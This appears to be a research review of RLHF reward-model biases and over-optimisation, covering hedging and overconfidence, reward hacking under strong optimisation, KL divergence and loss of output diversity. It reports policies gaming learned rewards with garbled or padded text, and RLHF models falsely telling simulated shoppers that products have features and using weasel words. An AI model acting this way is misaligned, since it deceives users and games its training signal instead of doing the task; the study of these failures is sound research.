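| Share of preferred texts with such a phrase | – | 2.72% | 4.47% |
| Share of rejected texts with such a phrase | – | 2.95% | 5.02% |
| How often people relied on the answer | about 90% | about 90% | about 10% |

Weakening phrases were less common in preferred texts than in rejected ones, but so were strengthening phrases. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones, and plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They disliked hedges but did not favour certainty. (One of the four datasets is synthetic, so not all of these preferences come from people.)

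The reward model penalised weakened answers far more than the raters did. It scored plain answers 5.9 points higher, which on the Bradley-Terry scale predicts that people will choose the plain answer 99.7% of the time, but the raters' votes imply a gap of about 0.2 points. The test may exaggerate the difference because, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, the scored responses were opening phrases such as "I think it's", and preference data probably contain few such fragments. But *One Bias After Another* found a similar penalty with complete answers. Hedging the correct answer lowered the accuracy of five reward models by 22.6% on average.

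Some of this penalty on hedging is reasonable, because a needless hedge makes a correct answer less useful. When the answer is wrong, a good reward model should score the hedged version higher, but all five gave the direct version the higher score.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the pretrained and supervised models used more weakening phrases than strengthening ones, and the RLHF model did the reverse. The pretrained and RLHF versions of Llama 2 models differed in the same way. However, 40 of the 49 prompts explicitly asked the models to express their level of certainty. Without such a request, the deployed models used either kind of phrase in at most 5% of answers.

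The OpenAssistant reward model's scores would explain both results if the developers' own reward models resembled it. It gives the highest scores to plain answers, which state no level of certainty. When the prompt requires the policy to state its certainty, an answer that expresses confidence scores 2.7 points higher than one that expresses doubt. The lack of hedges matters because people relied on plain answers as much as on confident ones.

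Raters who have no preference for confidence can still reward assertive answers if they miss the errors in them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either cautiously or assertively and hid this instruction from the raters. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers for factual errors. Raters missed more of these errors in the assertive answers. They also judged that cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers had found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

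In the same study, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 13B, the model trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the others. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

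### Asking for a number

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had models answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two supervised models gave a range of ratings, but versions trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers took answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and made two copies of each. They added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. A standard reward model and the implicit reward of a DPO model both consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair.

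Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. PPO-M gives the reward model extra training on answers with added confidence scores. It learns to prefer high confidence on answers that won their original comparison and low confidence on answers that lost. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer with its confidence rating removed, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains a point if the policy states full confidence and loses a point if it states zero confidence. The adjustments are reversed for an answer 1 point below average.

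The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on the commonsense questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. Average confidence is at most accuracy plus calibration error, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every group.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence | Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one |
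|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.8% | 20.8 | 92.6% | 59% |
| PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 93.7% | 58% |
| PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 | 99.7% | 51% |
| PPO-M, same prompts | 77.1% | 12.1 | 89.1% | 56% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 81.6% | 58% |

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but their figures for Llama are more mixed. Llama's calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons across six datasets and two ways of prompting. The model's stated confidence was already close to the top of the scale and seems to have risen by only about a point, while accuracy often rose by more.

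Stated confidence rose much further when some training prompts asked for a confidence score. The reward model's preference could then affect the score directly, and the policy appears to have stated near-total confidence in almost every answer, whether right or wrong. The covariance rule predicts this larger rise, because optimisation can only select for a confidence score if the sampled answers contain one. With Mistral 7B, adding these prompts made almost no difference on the same questions, but PPO-M again lowered the highest possible average confidence, from 95% to 88%.

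Lamparth and colleagues also found that stated confidence stayed at its starting level during RLHF with GRPO until they added a length penalty, which made the policy overconfident. Their starting model had already been through preference training, so its confidence may have had little room to rise further.

Both corrections reduced overconfidence, but they did little to help users tell right answers from wrong ones. PPO-C cut the calibration error to less than a quarter of the supervised model's, yet a right answer still had only a 58% chance of getting a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. Most of the improvement came from bringing the model's overall confidence closer to its accuracy.

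### When hedging or vagueness pays

Hedging can increase even when the judge checks for false claims. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In preference pairs labelled by AI judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, the model used 2.3 times as many hedges per answer as before, and 4.1 times as many instances of "seems to be". Some of the increase could come from longer answers.

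The researchers also rewrote 96 answers, changing "there is" to "there appears to be" and adding a stock opening about the visual information in the image. Three AI judges from 2026 scored the rewritten answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average. The experiment can't separate the effect of the hedges from that of the opening. If the hedges helped, it was probably because a judge checking for invented objects has less to fault when the model says only that an object appears to be there.

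*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), another image-captioning method, guards against this. Its judge compares the claims in captions, and a policy could score well by hedging everything. The method therefore allows each caption a number of hedges based on its length and multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each extra one, so five extra hedges cut the reward by 39%.

A policy can also become more assertive and more vague at once. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined models that earlier work had trained with RLHF to satisfy users of a simulated shop. In some conversations, the user wanted a feature but the model had no information about whether the product had it. Before RLHF, a Llama 3 8B model told the user so 62.3% of the time and claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time. After RLHF, the first figure fell to 9.7% and the second rose to 84.5%.

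Weasel words, such as "many experts say", became 26.8% more frequent in the same shop. This figure is less certain than the others because an AI judge identified the weasel words, and people often disagreed about what counted. Still, a single measure of "hedging" could go up or down here, depending on whether it counted vague qualifiers or admissions of ignorance. The reward for user satisfaction seems to have discouraged disappointing answers, however they were worded.

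### Confidence in recent models

Recent models still give most of their wrong answers without a hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was some evidence that an answer was wrong. But 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong too. When a question left out information needed to answer it, only 5.7% of attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption first.

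Stated confidence varies much more, both between models and between tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place could answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question categories, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best calibrated, so a developer's training methods don't produce the same level of confidence in all its models.

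OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the task matters:

- In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy.
- On the question-answering tasks in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it stated about 98% confidence in most of its answers but got only about 82% of them right.
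- A version called Sol Ultra attempted 100 open conjectures in geometry and analysis for Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. It gave itself an average 61.7% chance of success and resolved 10.3%.

A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when its individual ratings don't indicate which answers are right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify the author of an answer by age. Their average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, and confidence varied more with which model was answering than with whether the answer was right. None of these studies compares a model before and after preference training, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from RLHF.

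### What the change of direction implies

Whether a model hedges more or less seems to depend on what the judges reward. OpenAI told its labellers to reward humility, and InstructGPT hedged too much. The raters in Zhou and colleagues' datasets disliked hedges, and the RLHF models in the same study leaned towards certainty. AI judges of image descriptions favoured hedges, and DPO increased them. A systematic bias would explain this pattern, because reversing the sign of the reward gap should reverse the direction of drift. Missing data could make a policy hedge more or less, but there is no obvious reason for the resulting errors to follow the judges' preferences. Hedges are also familiar text, since they appear in about one in twenty answers in Zhou and colleagues' data.

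Comparing these projects gives weaker evidence than an experiment would, because they used different models, tasks and measures of hedging. A direct test would give two groups of labellers the same answers but different instructions about uncertainty, then train one policy on each group's votes. The comparison of ordinary PPO with PPO-M on the same prompts is closest to this test, since only the reward model differed. Correcting the reward model lowered stated confidence in both Llama and Mistral.

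The bias that PPO-M corrected also came partly from a gap in the data. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack answers with explicit confidence scores. Reward models therefore had to extrapolate when scoring answers that included "Confidence: 9", and they consistently favoured higher numbers, perhaps because they had learned to favour assertive language elsewhere. Sparse data and a systematic bias combined here, as they did when a few hundred biased comparisons made a reward model favour lists. Adding more ordinary comparisons would probably not have fixed the problem, since almost none would have included a confidence score, but comparisons made specifically to correct the bias did reduce it.

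## Do policies leave the region the preference data cover?

The best evidence for the data-sparse explanation is a set of summaries that are clearly unlike ordinary text. Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts under KL penalties of different strengths, and labellers compared the results with the posters' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, people liked them less and less while the reward model predicted that people would like them more, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

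One of these policies had reached a KL divergence of 250 from the base model. One poster summarised his own post by saying that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continued with a row of question marks, misspellings and swearing. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge used almost the same phrases about a landlord. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

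The summaries are roughly 50 tokens long, so a divergence of 250 is about 5 per token. A policy would reach that by always choosing tokens that the base model picks less than 1% of the time. The base model would practically never write such a summary, so labellers had almost certainly never seen one in a comparison. Missing data is the natural explanation for the high scores, and separately trained reward models would probably disagree about text like this.

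Even so, the policy seems to have exaggerated at least one familiar pattern. Nearly all the published examples end with a plea for help ("pls halp"). Stiennon and colleagues tested two later reward models on posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. They added "What should I do?" to a good summary, and the smaller reward model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time, the larger one about 25% of the time. Many other Reddit posts do ask for advice, so a reward model could learn that good summaries end with a request for it. Optimising against a bias like this may have pushed the garbled policy into text that nobody had rated. This is only a guess, because that policy was trained against an earlier reward model than the two tested.

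### Replacing people with a gold model

Human labels are too expensive for measuring over-optimisation in detail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

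If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas describe the change in true reward:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and b describes how fast further optimisation reduces that gain. Under best-of-N, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

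Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More preference data also raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

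Extra data helped, as the data-sparse explanation predicts, but it also makes a reward model more accurate on ordinary answers. Larger reward models did better without any new data, so better coverage can't explain that improvement. The paper also reports weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to best-of-1,000, whatever their size and amount of training data. If this is right, errors on ordinary answers predict much of what goes wrong under optimisation.

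The experiment also cannot test whether errors shared by real raters cause drift, because the gold model supplies both the labels and the true reward, which makes the labels correct by definition. The paper lists this as its main limitation.

### Can the true reward fall on familiar text?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the fall in true reward mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. Its argument starts from a simple case in which the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Here, optimisation partly selects for noise, so the true reward rises more slowly than the learned reward but never falls. Because the true reward did fall in the experiments, this kind of noise can't be the full explanation.

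Either unfamiliar text or a systematic bias towards something harmful can produce this curve. Suppose half of the base model's answers are accurate and, independently, 5% contain padding. Accuracy adds 2 points to both the learned reward and the true reward. Padding adds 1 point to the learned reward but subtracts 1 point from the true reward. The ideal policy then changes as follows.

| β | Accurate answers | Padded answers | Learned reward | True reward |
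|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 88% | 13% | 1.89 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 98% | 28% | 2.24 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 51% | 2.51 | 1.48 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 89% | 2.89 | 1.11 |

The true reward rises while accuracy can still improve, then falls as padding becomes more common. The accurate but padded answers that come to dominate make up 2.5% of the base model's answers, so 90,000 comparisons would include about 4,500 of them. A rise and fall in true reward therefore shows that the learned reward is wrong somewhere, but not whether the error is on familiar or unfamiliar text.

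DPO and its relatives also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula probably has no special meaning. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was not the only error. Smaller models, and models that stayed closer to the base model, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

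### What KL divergence can't tell us

These curves all plot reward against KL divergence, but a large divergence does not necessarily mean that the text is unfamiliar. Suppose the base model makes 30 independent stylistic choices in each answer, such as whether to open with a greeting, and goes each way half the time. A policy that always makes the same 30 choices has a KL divergence of about 21 nats from the base model. Every combination of choices, including the policy's, has a probability of about one in a billion under the base model, so by this measure the policy's answers are exactly as ordinary as the base model's.

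A policy can write strange text even when its KL divergence is small. If a kind of strange answer has a base rate of one in a million and the policy writes it 1% of the time, or on average once in every 100 prompts, the divergence is only about 0.08. Raising the share of answers with a caveat from 50% to 73% produces a larger divergence, about 0.11.

How far a policy moves from the base model also depends on the optimisation method. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers rated best-of-N and PPO policies with the same average learned reward about equally good, although the PPO policies were further from the base model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* likewise found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-N. It warns against using KL to compare methods, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the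 learned reward or the gold-standard reward it approximates, while a small, well-aimed change can alter the policy's behaviour a lot.

In the same experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, policies had about the same true reward with or without the penalty. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Are hacked answers outliers?

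A better measure would test whether an answer is unusual for the reward model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model, InfoRM, partly for this purpose. It compresses each answer into a set of numbers before scoring it. Training favours numbers that predict people's preferences and penalises any other information they carry about the answer.

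The base model's answers form a cluster in this compressed space. Miao and colleagues measured how far each of the trained policy's answers lay from the cluster's centre, using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the base model's answers vary little. Across four language model families and 15 datasets, hacked answers lay far outside the cluster, while the policy's other answers stayed close to it. The share of outliers was low early in training and then rose sharply.

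This timing fits the data-sparse explanation, but the result depends heavily on which answers counted as hacked. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked using a list of known symptoms: excessive caution, missing the point, and wordy or repetitive text. It would probably have labelled an answer with unnecessary bold text or mild flattery as normal. The result therefore applies to conspicuous failures and provides little information about the milder drift that makes up most of the evidence on formatting and agreement.

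An outlier in this space is also not necessarily rare as text, or rare in the preference data:

- The distances are from the base model's answers. Miao and colleagues trained their base models on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, but trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. An overcautious refusal could be unusual for the base model and still common in Anthropic's data.
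- The space mainly holds information that predicts preference. An answer can lie far out because InfoRM considers it much worse than usual, which would mean that the preference data had taught it enough to recognise the problem.
- In a standard reward model's internal space, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. If hacked answers were simply strange text, we might expect them to stand out there as well.

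A more direct test would be to search the preference data for answers similar to the hacked ones and count how often raters compared them with better answers.

Miao and colleagues' comparison of reward models may be better evidence for the data-sparse explanation. With Llama 2 7B, InfoRM and a standard reward model both scored just under 74% on held-out helpfulness comparisons. On RewardBench, which differs from the training data, InfoRM scored 68.7% and the standard model 64.9%. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with InfoRM on 58.5% of helpfulness prompts and the other policy on 13.9%. InfoRM thus produced a much better policy while being more accurate on unfamiliar comparisons but hardly more accurate on familiar ones. However, reward models with equal overall accuracy can have different biases, as Zhao and colleagues' models did after they were corrected for length. InfoRM's policies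 also wrote much shorter answers, so part of its advantage could come from a weaker length bias on ordinary text.

### Keeping the policy near familiar answers

If unfamiliar answers cause the problem, developers should be able to reduce it by keeping the policy near behaviour that the data support. The ordinary KL penalty is meant to do this by comparing probabilities token by token. Miao and colleagues instead compress each answer and subtract a multiple of its distance from the cluster, so the policy can choose different words as long as the compressed version stays close to the cluster. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this is equivalent to lowering rewards where the reward model has little data. One assumption is that the preference data come from the base model, which was not the case in their experiments.

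On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 rated the Llama 2 policy with the distance penalty above one with a KL penalty in 57% of comparisons and below it in 13%, with the rest ties. Against a policy with no penalty, it won by only 28% to 24%. So with InfoRM as the reward model, the KL penalty limited the policy's improvement, and there was little hacking left for the distance penalty to prevent. On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM's policies still showed some hacking, the distance penalty beat no penalty by 39% to 16%. Distance from familiar answers seems to matter more for some kinds of prompt than for others.

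### Refitting the reward model to the new policy

Developers can update the reward model as the policy changes, instead of restricting the policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) do this without collecting new labels in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They point out that when a reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly, ordinary training favours accuracy on answers the base model writes often. That compromise suits the policy less as it changes, and even unlimited data from the base model would not fix this.

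Their correction is importance weighting, which makes a comparison count for more if the current policy is likelier to write its two answers. For preferred answer A and rejected answer B, the weight is

(π(A) / π₀(A)) × (π(B) / π₀(B))

where π is the current policy and π₀ the base model. If the policy is three times as likely as the base model to write each answer, the pair counts nine times as much. If it is a third as likely to write each, the pair counts one ninth as much. The method trains the policy for a while, refits the reward model to the old comparisons with these weights, and then continues training the policy. At each refit it also moves the reference point of the KL penalty from the base model to the current policy.

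Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with a gold reward model as the judge. Over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the average win rate against summaries written by the Reddit posters was 62.9% for PPO and 73.6% for the new method with three stages of training. Further single runs tested the new method's parts separately.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
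| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Moving reference and refitted reward model, two stages | 68.6% |
| Moving reference and refitted reward model, three stages | 71.7% |

Most of the gain came from moving the KL reference, which doesn't change the reward model. Refitting the reward model added 1 to 4 points, while win rates in the main experiment typically varied by 2 or 3 points between runs. The method also did better than PPO when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, with a win rate of 70.4% compared with 57.0%, but that comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

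The weights were also much weaker than the formula suggests. Full importance weights vary so widely that a few pairs can dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues limited the ratio to at most 10 and raised it to the power of 0.001. No pair could gain more than about 0.2% in weight, and a pair would lose a tenth of its weight only if it became about e^100 times less likely. An experiment without the limit gave almost the same win rate. Because the weights were so nearly equal, the improvement is hard to attribute to a close fit between the reward model and the new policy.

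The moving KL reference let the policy move further from the base model under the original reward model, and the true reward rose by about 8 percentage points. Weakening the KL penalty in PPO also helped, though less than the full method. The region just beyond where the usual penalty keeps the policy was therefore mostly safe, at least according to the gold model.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) applies importance weights to DPO-type training, again with a gold reward model. When regularisation was weak, the weighted version stayed close to the base model and avoided over-optimisation. When regularisation was stronger, it moved further from the base model than competing methods and performed better. The first result could come from the policy staying close to the base model rather than from more accurate rewards.

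A weighting scheme can only change the weight of comparisons already in the data, so it cannot supply the missing information if none of them include a summary like the garbled ones.

### Does the reward model become less accurate?

The most direct test is to compare a reward model's preferences with people's on the policy's own answers. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers on 71% of pairs when a supervised model had written both summaries, but on only 62% when the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback.

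That drop may not come from missing data. ROUGE, a formula that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, also agreed with labellers less often, falling from about 57% to about 50%. ROUGE isn't trained on comparisons, so missing training data can't explain its drop. A more likely reason is that the trained policy's summaries were closer to each other in quality, which made them harder for any judge to compare. Even on the supervised model's summaries, two labellers agreed with each other only 69% of the time. The reward model's drop would be good evidence of missing data only if labellers' agreement with each other fell by less.

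Comparing two answers from the same policy can also hide the fact that the reward model overrates both. If the reward model gives every garbled summary 3 extra points for including a plea for help, those points cancel when it compares two such summaries. It could therefore rank them sensibly while overrating all of them. To detect this, researchers have to compare the policy's answers with the base model's. Stiennon and colleagues made a similar comparison between their policies' summaries and human-written ones.

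Ackermann and colleagues tracked a reward model's accuracy throughout training in a toy problem where each "answer" is a point on a plane and the reward model is a neural network with four hidden units. Its accuracy on the policy's own points dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. Refitting the reward model with full importance weights restored accuracy near the current policy. This shows that the mechanism can work as they describe, but such a small network is much less able to generalise than a language model.

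Reward models can score some unfamiliar text well. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). But in 42% of cases it preferred a post's title written twice to the same title written once, compared with 15% for the smaller model. Switching to news articles did much less damage than repeating the title, a kind of bad writing that people rarely produce. Distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to error unless we also know how the text differs.

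### How a bias leads to unfamiliar text

Optimisation determines the direction in which a policy leaves the preference data, and the reward model's biases on familiar text influence that direction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example. If longer answers are always better in the preference data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. The policy then writes longer and longer answers until they exceed the longest in the data, at which point extra length no longer helps. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, the researchers saw optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

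In this example, the reward model is accurate on all its training data and errs only outside it. If the raters also overvalue length, the drift is harmful from the start. Both cases end with the same overlong answers, so looking only at the final policy can't distinguish them.

New preference data could correct drift beyond the range of the original data. The policy mentioned earlier went from 150-word answers to 600-word ones, although its preference data stopped at 400. If raters compare 600-word answers with 400-word ones and prefer the shorter, a reward model trained on their votes should bring the policy back to about 400. But if the growth from 150 to 400 words came from a bias in the original votes, these new comparisons would not correct it. That would take something like Singhal and colleagues' method of balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers.

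The fitted curves make a similar prediction about collecting fresh labels during training. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal steps and trains a new reward model at each step, the reinforcement learning formula implies an extra gain in true reward of

b × d × log k

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round helps less than the one before. We should therefore expect shrinking gains from repeated labelling even if raters make no systematic mistakes. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Fresh labels also do not reduce the part of the error that the constant a describes, which lowers the return on optimisation from the first step.

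## Does the text become stranger or more typical?

The garbled summaries show that strong optimisation can push a policy into text that almost nobody writes. But most drift doesn't seem to lead to unusual answers. In the clearest test so far, a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, assigned higher rather than lower probability to the text of ordinary trained models.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had seven checkpoints from two open model families write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They measured the surprise of the stories under the other family's pretrained model, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that model gave each token. Lower surprise means more predictable text.

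| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.915 | 2.105 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | −7.7% | – |

The stories became more predictable, but the whole drop came at supervised fine-tuning. DPO slightly reversed it.

The policies had nevertheless moved a long way. OLMo-2's final model assigned its own stories a log-probability 0.58 nats per token higher than its pretrained version did. That difference is a rough estimate of the KL divergence per token, so the divergence for a 200-token story is about 116 nats. As in the example of the 30 stylistic choices, the divergence was large even though the text was not strange.

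An average can hide a minority of strange answers, such as the outliers that Miao and colleagues found. Text can also become more predictable overall while a few words, such as "delve", become far more common than in human writing.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that preference data reward predictable text directly. They call this typicality bias: people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. Their model of the reward is

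r(y) = true reward(y) + α × log π₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias and π₀(y) is the probability that a pretrained model gives the answer.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then fitted a logistic regression that used the difference in average log-probability per token to predict which answer was rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

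In four other datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. These comparisons didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, so they are weaker evidence about human preferences.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clumsy or badly organised answer can be both less probable and less helpful. Length may also matter, because raters often prefer longer answers. These tend to have lower average surprise, since the opening tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict. The regression didn't include length, so 0.57 may overstate how much raters prefer familiar text for its own sake.

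Zhang and colleagues then put their reward into the formula for the ideal policy, with the pretrained model as the starting point:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true reward(y))

In the paper's notation, β is the reciprocal, so the exponent is 1 + α/β. Any exponent above 1 sharpens the distribution. Suppose a model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. An exponent of 2 raises the first joke's share to 66%, and an exponent of 5 raises it to 92%. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked five times for a joke about cars gave the same one, about a fork in the road, every time.

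The estimated α comes from per-token averages, but this formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so we have to divide α by the answer's length. For a 20-token joke, 0.57 becomes about 0.03, and at β = 50 the exponent is 2.4. For a 200-token answer, the exponent is only 1.14, which is similar to lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.88. A bias of this size could therefore make short answers very repetitive, but would narrow long ones much less unless the optimisation pressure was higher.

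### How a correct reward can narrow the answers

Typicality bias is an error in the reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the ideal policy can concentrate on very few answers even when the reward is correct. For any two answers A and B,

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × exp(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A really is slightly better and scores 0.1 points more. At β = 1,000, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, optimisation multiplies the odds of A over B by more than 10⁴³, so the policy practically never produces B, however good B is.

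The same arithmetic applies when raters disagree. If 55% of raters prefer one of two viewpoints, a perfectly fitted reward model scores it 0.2 points higher. A policy that began by expressing each viewpoint half the time would express the majority viewpoint 88% of the time at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism. This narrowed the models' default answers towards that side and also made them worse at answering from the other side when told to. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty increased this loss of ability after the same number of steps. In most failures, the models also could not recognise which answer matched the requested viewpoint, and extra training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability.

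If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same whatever the value of β. A model that gives one correct solution a hundred times as often as another will continue to do so. If the rarer answer scores higher, β determines which one the policy prefers. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a common answer worth 0.75 and a rarer one worth 1. The formula predicted that the policy would switch to preferring the rarer answer at β = 7.6, and in the simulation it switched between 6.7 and 10. The same reward can therefore favour typical text under weak optimisation pressure and unusual text under strong pressure.

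GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward of every answer above a quality threshold so that the ideal policy gives all these answers the same probability. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, this amounts to adding a typicality bias of α = −1/β among the good answers, which makes the exponent zero. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the remedy increased variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules.

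Real training can narrow the answers further than the formula predicts. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (*Diverse Preference Optimization*, 2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation 10,000 times. The name "Astrid" appeared in more than 10% of the answers. They then ran DPO with a reward based only on whether the output had the required format. All valid answers scored the same, so the ideal policy would have kept their proportions, but variety fell. It fell further when DPO used fresh samples from the policy during training.

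*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the best outcome is to remove the wrong ones and leave the proportions of the rest unchanged. A neural network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. If the KL penalty is weak, the best policy it can represent may repeat a few reliable answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces a similar collapse to the goal of maximising average reward rather than to poor exploration.

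### Which stage of training removes the variety?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all built from the same pretrained model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

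| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the written reasoning of two other models and lost most of its variety before any preference training. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the variety. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had less left. RL-Zero skipped both earlier stages and kept most of its variety, but it was much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems compared with Think's 93%.

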